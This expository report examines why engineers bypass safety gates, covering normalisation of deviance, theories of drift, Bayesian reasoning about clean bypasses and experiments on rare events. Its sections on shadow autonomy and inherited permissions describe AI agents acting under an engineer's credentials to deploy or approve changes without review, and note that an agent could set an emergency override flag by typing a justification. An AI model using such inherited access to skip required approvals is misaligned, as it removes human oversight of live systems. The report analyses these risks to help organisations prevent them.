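# How engineers come to bypass safety gates, and what discourages it

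## Gates, bypasses and exceptions

A safety gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. Examples include railway interlocks, the tests a program must pass before release, the second signature on a drug order and the on-screen box where a person confirms a command. People who work with gates sometimes bypass them, mostly to get the job done. Much of the research on why grew out of two disasters of 1986, the explosion of the reactor at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A central question is how a departure meant as a single exception becomes a whole group's normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied Challenger, called this process the normalisation of deviance. Software companies now face the same question with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running commands themselves. When an engineer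 at one of these companies skips a check, an agent as well as a person may be able to act without it.

### A change at three in the morning

Suppose a software team requires a second engineer to approve every change to the live version of its online service. One night the service fails. The engineer on call quickly finds the fault and writes a one-line fix, but nobody who could approve it is awake. Her account has administrator rights, which she needs for other duties and which also let her install the fix without approval. She installs it, the service recovers, and she goes back to bed without telling anyone.

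The team's rule is a gate, and the engineer's act is a bypass because she went ahead without passing a gate that the rules require. The word implies neither bad intent nor a bad result, and her fix may have had no faults.

Google enforces a rule of this kind automatically. Most of its source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a further check in Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres. Before starting a program, Borg checks whether the code and its settings meet the policy for that service, which normally means that they came through the reviewed repository. If they do not, Borg does not start the program, even when the person asking is otherwise authorised to deploy it. Unlike an ordinary permission, which depends on who is asking, a gate depends on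 what has already happened to the thing requested.

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits its own engineers' access, lists several benefits of requiring a second person's approval. A colleague may catch a mistake, an insider with bad intentions risks discovery, an outside attacker has to compromise two people instead of one, and the approvals leave a record for investigators. The team lost all of these benefits on the night of the outage. The most important was probably having a rested colleague read the line before customers depended on it.

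Hurried fixes do go wrong in this way. *Normalization of deviance*, Luu's essay on software companies, describes an outage that began when someone noticed a slow database service. The rule was to release changes in slow stages, but this person sent a fix to every machine at once to keep the slowdown from spreading, the same motive the night engineer had. The fix exposed a bug that took the service down worldwide. Luu doesn't name the company or the year, so outsiders can't check the story.

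### Errors and violations

A missing approval may be the result of an error rather than a deliberate bypass, and the difference matters for discipline and prevention. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Errors include slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting a step) and mistakes (doing the wrong thing while believing it to be right).

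On the software team, an engineer who means to install a change on a test machine but types the name of the live one has made a slip. Forgetting to ask for approval is a lapse. A new colleague who thinks the rule covers program code but not configuration files has made a mistake. In each case an unapproved change reaches customers, and the log may look the same as it did after the night of the outage. HSE warns that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. This confusion matters in practice because better training helps with mistakes, does little for slips, and does nothing about a rule that people understand but cannot follow.

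Violations are also more dangerous when combined with errors. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), the British psychologist James Reason argues that breaking a rule need not hurt anyone, but that the errors people make while breaking it are often what kills them. For example, a driver going 100 miles an hour may be safe until he misjudges a distance. Similarly, if a tired engineer mistypes a fix and skips review, the mistake goes straight to customers.

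### Reason's kinds of violation

Reason's chapter describes four kinds of violation, which differ in what drives them.

Routine violations tend to save effort. They are common where a procedure is clumsy and where people are rarely punished for breaking it or rewarded for following it. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people make across the grass in a city park when the paved paths don't go where they want to walk. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) calls a violation routine once it has become a group's normal way of working, so newcomers may learn it without realising that it breaks a rule. The guidance cites the inquiry into the Clapham rail crash, which found that maintenance staff routinely skipped the prescribed method for certain tasks. It also cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed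 all the rules. That figure does not show how many rules they broke.

Optimising violations serve a personal purpose unrelated to the task. In Reason's example, bored mariners on long voyages show off their ship-handling by steering closer to approaching ships than the rules allow, which contributed to several collisions. A software counterpart would be an engineer who releases straight to customers for the thrill of it. Reason hesitates to call this a separate type, and HSE's three-part classification leaves it out.

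Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, are mainly the fault of the workplace. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until everything had stopped before climbing down to couple the wagons. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended, so a shunter could connect it only at the moment of impact, when the buffers were squeezed together. Shunters therefore stood between the wagons, and some died there every year. Reason attributes such violations to the way organisations amend their rules after each accident, usually by prohibiting something. Each amendment reduces the range of permitted actions, but the job still requires the same range as before.

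Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar circumstances. In one example, two people are inspecting a pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses from poisonous gas. His colleague has been trained to stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in too and also collapses. Reason also classes most of the Chernobyl operators' last actions as exceptional violations, because they shut down one safety system after another to continue a test they should have abandoned.

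A violation can also be the right thing to do. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, uses the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River as its example of an exceptional violation. On the oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to a muster point that lay in the path of the later fireball. Reason reports that most of those who obeyed died, while divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down towards the sea were among the survivors. Any measure against bypasses has to allow for such cases, which is one reason organisations write exceptions into their rules.

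*Bending the rules* (2016), a study of oil and gas work in the North Sea, links three of the kinds of violation to the state of the written procedures. Poor procedures lead to routine violations, poor coverage of special situations leads to situational ones, and the lack of any procedure leads to exceptional ones. The study also found that workers' opinions of the procedures matched their actual quality rather poorly. An engineer's complaint that the approval rule is useless is therefore weak evidence that it is.

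The night engineer's bypass is situational, because her team requires two people for every change but puts only one on duty at night. She can't repair the service before morning without breaking the rule. Reason observes that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find that the new way is also easier, and it becomes a habit. If she installs her next fix alone at noon, with three colleagues at their desks, a shortage of approvers no longer explains the bypass.

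### Exceptions, empty approvals and changed rules

A change can reach customers in several different ways without a colleague having read it carefully. People easily confuse these, partly because the engineer may type the same commands each time. The trace each one leaves is usually the best way to tell them apart.

| Event | How the change reached customers | What someone checking later finds |
|---|---|---|
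| Unrecorded bypass | The engineer installed it alone | No approval, and no reason for its absence |
| Authorised exception | The engineer installed it alone, with leave from someone entitled to give it | The permission, the reason and a name |
| Approval without reading | A colleague approved it without looking | Two names, as after a real review |
| Change to the rule | The engineer installed it alone, as the new rule allows | The new rule and the decision behind it |

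An exception, which some industries call a waiver, is a bypass that someone with the authority to do so has allowed and recorded. A manager who says "just do it" over the telephone and writes nothing down has not made an exception, and neither has an engineer who relies only on seniority. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, another chapter from Google, Adkins, Valchev and colleagues insist that even the owner of a body of code should put changes through review. They also suggest giving a standing group the power to grant exceptions quickly in a prolonged crisis, and flagging each one so that somebody deals with it afterwards.

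An organisation can also authorise a class of exceptions in advance. In an emergency, a Google developer may override the deployment check with a special flag, a form of "break-glass" access, but has to give a justification. According to Google, the system then logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. With such a flag, the night engineer could have repaired the service just as fast and left a record for her colleagues to discuss the next day.

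Approval without reading is harder to detect than an open bypass, because the change has formally passed the gate and nobody has broken the letter of the rule. Barrett and colleagues explain that it can happen when an engineer does not feel able to refuse a request from a manager, a senior colleague, or someone standing over their desk. They advise anyone building an approval system to make sure first that people can say no. Adkins and colleagues point out that a reviewer who does not know what to look for also adds little protection. For an investigator, such an approval can be worse than an open bypass, because the log makes it look as if two people considered the change.

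Finally, the team may change the rule itself. For example, it could let an on-call engineer restore an earlier, already approved version of the software without asking anyone, so that doing so would no longer be a bypass. Google treats any change to a service's deployment policy as a code change that needs review, so nobody can loosen the gate alone. It also acknowledges that human review before release suits some work badly, such as repeated small revisions to machine-learning code, and says it uses other controls there. A team that changes its rule openly may still choose badly, but its members know what they chose and can reverse it.

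### Shadow autonomy

In this report, shadow autonomy means freedom to act that an engineer takes, or gives to an AI agent, without the approval the team's rules require and usually without a record. The night engineer took it for herself. If the team's rules forbid auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking a person each time, an engineer who turns it on gives the agent shadow autonomy.

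"Shadow autonomy" is not an established term, and it differs from the "shadow agents" of the trade press. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarising a security forecast from Google, uses "shadow agents" for unauthorised AI agents that employees deploy on their own. Kaganovich, of Google Cloud's security office, presents them as the successors of "shadow IT", the devices and programs that staff bring to work unasked. A shadow agent is one the organisation does not know about, whereas shadow autonomy concerns what somebody lets an agent do. A company may have registered and approved an agent, and an engineer may still let it change the live system without the second approval. Conversely, an unregistered agent may only draft changes, all of which a second engineer reads.

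It is unclear how common unapproved agents are, or how often engineers exempt approved agents from required checks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82% of surveyed organisations had found at least one unknown agent or automated workflow in the past year. That figure is not for agents alone, and the alliance, an industry body, ran the survey with Token Security, a vendor in this market. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, found widespread unsanctioned use of AI there, but mostly with a person in the loop and with little sign of agents running by themselves. Both results can be true because they concern different workplaces and count different things. Neither study measures how often engineers exempt approved agents from required checks.

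### Inherited permissions

An agent needs an account to act through, and the quickest way to supply one is to run the agent on the engineer's own computer, logged in as the engineer. The systems it contacts then receive the engineer's credentials and usually cannot distinguish a program's commands from a person's. Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* states that such agents inherit the permissions of the employee who deployed them, and often use those permissions without a second approval after the first instruction.

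Suppose the night engineer, instead of writing the fix herself, tells an agent running under her account to get the service back up. Her administrator rights let the agent install the fix directly. If her account can approve colleagues' changes, the agent may be able to do that too. On ordinary days, she held back only because she knew the rule and would have had to face her colleagues. The agent gets her credentials without those restraints. She can write the rule into the agent's instructions, but an instruction is not a gate, because nothing stops the action if the agent fails to follow it.

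Security engineers knew from simpler tools that a program can have more authority than its job requires. Barrett and colleagues advise against giving a tool its user's authority by default. Their example is a program that only needs to replace a configuration file on web servers. If it logs in with the web server's full account, it can also shut the server down permanently or read any data that account can reach, and a bug in it could stop all the servers at once. They recommend a narrow connection that accepts only a new configuration file.

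A gate that examines the action itself also works on agents. Google's deployment check would refuse unreviewed code from an engineer's agent just as it would from the engineer. The emergency flag is a weak point, because an agent whose account can set it can presumably also type a justification. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues also describe requiring the person to confirm the request on a separate, specially secured phone. They designed this step against attackers who have taken over a workstation, but it would also prevent an agent confined to that workstation from completing the operation alone.

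### Kinds of evidence

An unrecorded bypass that does no harm leaves almost no evidence, which is a problem for every research method. Accident investigators can compel testimony and reconstruct years of decisions, so their reports give the fullest accounts of how a particular group came to ignore a particular gate. But they start from a disaster and seldom establish how often the same shortcut had caused no harm. James Reason, for example, can say only that the Chernobyl operators, and the crew of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, had "probably" broken rules with impunity before.

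Experiments can show cause and effect, because the researcher decides who experiences a harmless near miss. But they are artificial, since participants risk little and usually have no colleagues waiting for the system to come back. The best sources on how often bypasses happen are observers in cockpits and hospital wards, and the logs of code repositories. Observers may change the behaviour they are watching, and logs don't show whether a reviewer checked a change carefully before approving it.

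Incident reports from software and AI companies describe the situations closest to the night engineer's, and they are nearly the only public accounts of agents acting on permissions that someone else left open. The company writes the report and chooses which incidents to publish, and customers and regulators are among the readers. A report can show that a kind of failure happened, and often how, but the number of published reports is a poor measure of how often it happened.

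## Theories of how an exception becomes the practice

Writers on safety mostly draw on four explanations of how a departure from a rule becomes normal practice. Diane Vaughan developed hers from the space shuttle, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen from industrial plants and transport, the American army officer Scott Snook from a friendly-fire shooting, and the French physician René Amalberti from hospitals. The explanations differ on what changes, whether the change has to end in an accident, and above all whether anyone involved knowingly breaks a rule, although people often cite them together as a single theory of "drift".

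### A standard that moves

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) describes a cycle that NASA repeated with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a damaged seal. They officially recorded it as a possible hazard, reviewed the evidence, and concluded that a seal with that much damage would still hold. NASA then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the accepted damage became the new baseline. At the next review, the engineers compared any new damage with that baseline instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage.

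Suppose the night engineer's team may release new software only when all 400 automatic tests pass. One test begins to fail occasionally. The team investigates, blames a slow test machine, and records its decision to release anyway, and nothing goes wrong. When two more tests start failing, the team discusses whether three failures are much worse than one. A year later it is releasing with fifteen failures, each with a signed explanation. Nobody has bypassed the gate, but it now blocks much less than it used to.

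In *System Effects*, Vaughan later compared Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003, and asked why competent engineers had not noticed how far their practice had shifted. Part of her answer is the order in which the evidence reached them. Signals were mixed because flights with damage were followed by flights with less or none, which convinced the engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. Some signals were weak because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The shuttle also came back with something wrong on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out.

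NASA's safety gate, the Flight Readiness Review, should have broken the cycle. It had four tiers, was open to all and was meant to be adversarial. But the senior people in it depended on the project engineers for information about the seals, and confirmed the engineers' conclusion each time. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the problem, but the way information moved up the hierarchy obscured how serious it was. Schedule pressure also had more effect on ambiguous problems than on clear threats. NASA halted flights for threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a thorough analysis of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

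The engineers Vaughan describes did not bypass a safety gate in the previous section's sense, because NASA changed its standard openly. It made many small changes, and nobody added them up.

### Pressure towards the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, started from the pressures on people at work and pictured the ways a group could do its job as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company fails financially, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, instructions don't settle every detail, so people have a good deal of freedom and try different ways of working. He compared these small variations to the random movement of gas molecules.

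Managers try to cut costs, which pushes the work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which pushes it away from overload. Both push it towards the edge of safe operation, and Rasmussen thought it very likely that the work would migrate there. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while somebody keeps it up.

People have trouble seeing the safety edge because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and breaking through one has no visible effect. Where the edge lies for one person also depends on what other people have done to the other layers. For example, the night engineer might skip review on small fixes, expecting the automatic tests to catch anything serious. A colleague, tired of waiting, might switch off the slowest tests, believing that a reviewer reads every change. Each shortcut is fairly safe as long as the other person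 follows the rules, but neither can see the other's shortcut. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay over time wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. Rasmussen argued that if an extra precaution had blocked that particular trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later. He found this pattern in court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry. At Zeebrugge, different people had decided on the ship's equipment, loading, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to make their own part of the operation efficient, but none could see the whole.

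His examples are all disasters, so they cannot show how often work moves towards the edge and then stops or moves back. The model also has no units, so a manager can use it to ask which way pressures are pushing a team, but not to work out how close the team is to an accident.

### Local habits and tolerated violations

In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook studied how two American fighter aircraft shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. He called the mechanism practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

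Planners first write procedures for an operation as a whole, and each unit adapts those that do not suit its own work. The adapted versions work day after day, and through repetition the unit comes to treat them as the proper way to do things. Every unit still expects the others to follow the written procedures. This matters little while the units rarely interact, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly have to act together.

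Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Rasmussen's boundary with Snook's gap between how people say they work and how they actually work. Such a gap can cause damage even when neither group's habit looks especially risky. For example, a company's on-call engineers might get used to restarting the service without opening a ticket, while its security team, assuming that every genuine restart has a ticket, gets used to treating the rest as break-ins. Both habits could work well enough until the first serious outage, when security locks the on-call engineer out halfway through the repair.

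In *Violations and migrations in health care*, Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) built on Rasmussen's model to describe how violations develop after they first appear. A new safety rule usually slows work down, but managers still ask for the same output or more, so staff soon begin to depart from the rule. These early departures rarely hurt anyone, because a well-built system has wide safety margins, and supervisors often tolerate or even encourage them because they get the work done. The practice may then stabilise, die back, or progress until it harms someone. Rasmussen had less to say about practices that stabilise before they cause an accident.

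On the night engineer's team, a stable violation might be a custom of making one-line fixes without approval at night, which everyone knows about, including the manager. The custom could stay unchanged indefinitely, but it could also encourage one engineer to change the customer database alone on a weekday afternoon. Amalberti and colleagues think that organisations can manage violations but not eliminate them. They recommend different measures for different phases, including relaxing the constraints, getting colleagues to watch one another, and restricting dangerous individuals.

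They also point out that a very safe system with many rules paradoxically offers more opportunities for violations, since a violation requires a rule to break. Violations may even outnumber errors in such a system. A high count of violations is therefore a poor sign of danger unless one also knows which rules people are breaking and how far they depart from them.

### Whether anyone knowingly breaks a rule

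Amalberti and colleagues define a violation as deliberate. Vaughan reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Challenger. According to a summary of her book by Psych Safety, a guide to safety research, she rejected the accepted story that managers under pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers' objections. She found that nobody had broken a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. In her later chapter, she adds that the rules reassured people at NASA, who believed they had done everything possible for safety by following all of them. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal and acceptable to people inside an organisation.

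Rasmussen thought that whether people know they are breaking a rule explains rather little. In practice, he wrote, people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by following them exactly. Even operators of nuclear plants modify their instructions, and their violations look rational given their workload and the time they have. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that person is likely to take the blame. Snook similarly thought that the people involved in the shooting had behaved much as one would expect.

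Later writers have stretched Vaughan's term to cover plainly deliberate rule-breaking. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, applied it to hospital staff who disregard well-known standards, sometimes brazenly. A veteran nurse told him about a newborn unit whose rules required a second nurse to watch whenever someone threw away a leftover drug, and then to enter her own password at the medicine cabinet. The nurses were busy and disliked interrupting one another, so they shared their passwords and each entered both. The log therefore showed two names even though no second nurse had watched.

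The nurses also felt insulted, because the rule existed to stop staff from stealing drugs and they were not thieves. Banja thinks it is common for people who feel no temptation to do what a rule forbids to see the rule as unnecessary, at least for themselves. Others say they break a rule for the patient's good. One staff member who drew blood from newborns used to tear a fingertip off her glove, against the infection rules, because she could not feel a baby's vein through the latex. She stopped only after her supervisor had confronted her three times. These individual stories illustrate how staff justify a bypass, but they don't establish how common each justification is.

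The looser meaning is now the popular one. Acord's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (2025) applies Vaughan's term in this sense to the US Army. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains Challenger itself as a departure from safety protocols, a reading Vaughan disputed.

The difference matters for prevention. The nurses knew the rule, so their hospital could have explained it, enforced it or fitted the cabinet with a fingerprint reader. NASA had no broken rule to enforce, so someone would have had to check how far the accepted damage had departed from the original design.

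Engineers may start a practice knowing that it departs from the rules, and newcomers may later follow it innocently because they learned it as the normal way of working. McGaffigan (2022), in *Avoiding "Drift" Into Harm*, observes that such a practice becomes entrenched when staff who notice it are afraid to speak up or have seen earlier reports lead to nothing.

### What fifty clean bypasses show

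All four explanations rely on the fact that breaking a rule usually does no visible harm. Patient Safety Solutions, summarising a review by Wilbanks and Gardenier, says that hospitals write a new procedure after an incident and staff gradually stop following it because nothing similar happens again. A worked example shows that a period without incidents is weak evidence that skipping the procedure is safe.

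Suppose that one change in 500 carries a serious defect that only the approval gate would catch. An engineer who bypasses the gate 50 times has about a 90% chance (0.998^50) of seeing no harm. In a team of twenty such engineers, about eighteen will see none. But together the twenty make 1,000 bypasses, which will cause two serious failures on average and have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.998^1000) of causing at least one.

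An engineer who has bypassed a gate 50 times without a failure, and judges only by those outcomes, puts the risk at zero. A Bayesian combines the new evidence with what she believed before, and lowers her estimate much less. Suppose her earlier knowledge is worth about as much as having seen one serious defect in 500 past changes. Statisticians can express this as a Beta(1, 499) distribution, a spread of possible defect rates whose average is 1/(1 + 499), or 1 in 500. Each clean bypass adds one to the second number, so after 50 of them she has Beta(1, 549), with an average of 1 in 550. Her estimate of the risk has fallen from 0.20% to 0.18%.

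How far she should lower her estimate depends on how much evidence supported the original figure. If 1 in 500 was a rough guess with the weight of 50 past changes (Beta(0.1, 49.9)), then 50 clean bypasses still only halve the estimate, to 1 in 1,000.

The engineer can also ignore earlier beliefs and ask which defect rates the record rules out. If the true rate were 5.8%, about 1 in 17, a run of 50 clean bypasses would still happen 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, 50 clean bypasses cannot exclude a rate as high as 5.8%, which is 29 times the real one. To exclude every rate above 1 in 500, the engineer would need about 1,500 clean bypasses in a row, which would take almost 29 years at one a week.

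| Clean bypasses in a row | Chance of such a run if the rate is 1 in 500 | Bayesian estimate afterwards, from Beta(1, 499) | Highest rate the run cannot exclude (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1 in 550 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 67% | 1 in 700 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 1 in 1,500 | 0.3% |

The figure of 1 in 500 is invented, and the results depend on several assumptions. One is that every change is equally likely to be defective. Engineers may bypass gates mainly for trivial changes, which are safer, or for hurried repairs at night, which are probably more dangerous. Another is that defects are independent, so a defect in one change does not affect the chance of a defect in another. Twenty people working on the same program may share a misunderstanding that causes defects in several changes. Failures then cluster, and the chance of at least one is below 86% for the same average number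 of failures.

The 86% also assumes the rate is exactly 1 in 500. The Bayesian is unsure of the rate, and before any of the 1,000 bypasses she puts the chance of at least one failure at 1 − 499/1,499, or about 67%. Finally, the example assumes that every defect that gets through causes a failure and that the engineer hears about it. If complaints go to a different team, the engineer can infer even less from her clean record.

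The calculation leaves out the benefits of bypassing. If each of the 1,000 bypasses ended an outage an hour sooner, a team might reasonably accept two serious failures in return. But its members cannot weigh that trade if each thinks, from personal experience, that the risk is zero. Experiments on rare events can test whether people judge risks this way.

### Useful adaptation and hindsight

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to treating departures from procedure as steps towards disaster. Hollnagel argues that written procedures never quite fit the conditions of the day, so people constantly adjust what they do, and that these adjustments are why things usually go right. The same adjustments occasionally contribute to an accident. An investigator who finds such an adjustment in the hours before a disaster could also have found it on many ordinary days.

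Rasmussen's example of civil servants on strike supports this point, and Amalberti and colleagues accept that most violations improve performance and have limited consequences for safety. The woman who drew blood with a torn glove may well have spared some babies a second needle, but she also exposed them to infection.

Although Dekker wrote a book about drift, *Drift into Failure*, he objects that the path to an accident is visible only in hindsight. He stresses that the people involved see only a series of small, sensible decisions, which somebody who knows the outcome later connects. Rasmussen's comparison with gas molecules shows how this can mislead. A molecule moving at random will sometimes hit the wall of its container. Anyone who picks out that molecule and traces it backwards will find a path to the wall, even though nothing was pushing it there. Vaughan largely agrees about how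 things looked at the time. She writes that the damage to the shuttles seemed a clear signal of danger only after the accidents.

The objection defeats the common inference that a departure discovered after an accident must have been reckless. It is less convincing as a claim that nobody can detect drift in advance. The team with fifteen failing tests could compare its current practice with its original rule at any time, without waiting for an accident. Researchers can introduce a rule, count how many people follow it, and count again a year later. The calculation about the 50 clean bypasses does not depend on hindsight either.

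Warnings often exist beforehand too. In *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, Wiig described a pattern in which staff report near misses, thin staffing or skipped procedures, and the reports are taken less seriously because no harm follows. The article recommends that hospitals use patients' accounts of their care to look for such changes early. This would not fully answer Dekker unless someone also counted the false alarms, because every busy hospital receives complaints about staffing and most of them do not precede a disaster.

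The board that investigated the Columbia accident found few differences between its organisational causes and those of Challenger, 17 years earlier. This makes it harder to dismiss the pattern Vaughan described as a story fitted to one disaster, but it is not an independent test of her theory, because she worked on the board's staff.

Rasmussen proposed showing people the limits of safe operation, so that they can tell how close they are before anything goes wrong and can practise working near them. He doubted that just adding a wider safety margin would help, because people adapt to it and use it up. He thought that working near a known limit may be safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

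An adaptation's usefulness does not justify keeping it quiet, because a team can change its rule openly instead. Hollnagel himself wants organisations to study ordinary successful work, which would bring such shortcuts into the open. A secret shortcut is harder to defend, even if it is useful, because colleagues may rely on the check it skips. An engineer might switch off the slow tests, for example, while counting on a review that no longer takes place.

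## Experiments on near misses, rare harms and gradual rule-breaking

In the example of the 50 clean bypasses, the engineer put the risk at zero because she judged only by her own record. Psychologists have tested whether people treat rare harms this way, mostly by paying volunteers to choose between gambles on a computer. Their results are better at explaining why people repeat a bypass than why they try one in the first place. There is less evidence on how a bypass spreads to colleagues.

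### Odds on paper and odds from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen, and the other half had to learn them by pressing two buttons. Each press was free and drew one outcome at random, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every problem had 25 answers from each group.

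One of the problems resembles the night engineer's choice. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like the time spent getting an approval, or a 10% chance of losing 32, like a bypass that may cause an outage. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

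| First option | Second option | Chose the second after reading the odds | Chose the second after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 for certain | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 25% chance of winning 3 | 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

In the last two rows, the students also passed up unlikely prizes, so experience did not simply make them bolder. They chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its odds warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

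This was partly because the students stopped looking early. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected took the gamble.

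Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is seldom recent, so even an engineer with long experience may neglect it.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is bad luck in sampling. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students had mostly just not seen the rare outcomes often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond such sampling error. If sampling is the whole problem, a team can largely correct it by pooling its engineers' records, because the group will have seen failures that most individuals have not. Pooling will help less if people also discount failures they know about.

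Both sides agree that people who learn from experience choose differently, and many later experiments have found the same gap, which makes it the best-supported result in this section. But in the original experiment the largest loss cost a student only 64 cents, and an engineer who could take down a service might well be more careful. On the other hand, serious defects may be rarer than the rarest outcome in the experiment, which had a 2.5% chance. If only one change in 500 carries a serious defect, fewer than 2% of people would meet one in seven tries, so most engineers would get even less warning than the students did.

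### From the first bypass to the habit

An engineer considering skipping review for the first time is more like the students who read the odds. She knows what the gate is for, and she has no experience of skipping it without harm. People in that position tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, which should make her cautious.

That caution can fade quickly. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. At first they preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they preferred the gamble. Since people start out cautious, the first bypass probably needs some other cause, such as a rule that requires two people on a night when only one is working. Once an engineer has bypassed the gate, the lack of consequences makes the next bypass easier.

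In 2006, Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron described an example from outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which drivers could take with them to deter thieves. Within two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. Although they had paid for the protection, the effort seemed wasted each time they removed the panel and no thief came. This was not a controlled experiment, however, so they may have stopped for other reasons, such as finding the panel more awkward to carry than they had expected.

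In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues used a similar choice, in a setting closer to software, to study when people refuse a safety measure that is worth its price. In two of their three experiments, participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each and could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure costing 100 points. In one version the update always cost 10 points.

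One of Aharonov‐Majar and colleagues' results bears on Rasmussen's point about layered defences. When participants knew that automatic updates existed, they made fewer updates by hand, but this effect disappeared as they gained experience with the system. This suggests that knowing about a second layer can weaken the first even before anyone has a clean record to cite, although participants' reliance on the second layer did not last.

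People may still skip a check after it has been made easier. Roth, Wänke and Erev ran four laboratory experiments on single-click checks in *Click or skip*, and found that people decide whether to check much as they decide about other gambles they know from experience. Roth and colleagues point out that many consumers skip a link to terms and conditions when a quick look could save them money, yet check their phones while driving, which is illegal and dangerous. A likely reason is that phones often show something new, while the terms rarely contain a surprise. An approval screen that almost never reveals a fault has the same disadvantage as the terms.

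Engineers usually have both a written warning and their own experience. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) reports that, in earlier experiments, describing the odds made people give rare events more weight even when they already had some experience, but worked better on people with little. It therefore makes sense for a team to explain a gate to newcomers in their first week, before they have made fifty uneventful changes. However, the paper itself found especially strong neglect of rare events among people who received summaries repeatedly. A weekly dashboard that nearly always shows zero incidents could plausibly have that effect.

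Charging people for taking a shortcut does not reliably make them safer. In an experiment reported in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), a moderate charge on the more attractive of two risky options made people safer, but a heavy one made them less safe, presumably because they switched to the other risky option.

### Near misses

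Some bypasses go wrong but, by luck, do no harm. Suppose the night engineer's fix would have deleted customer records, but the database happened to be offline for maintenance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, call such an event a near miss, meaning a good outcome that depended on chance. Their definition excludes disasters that someone averts with a heroic last-minute effort. In several experiments, near misses made people less cautious, even though the engineer could learn a lot from an event that reveals a danger without doing harm.

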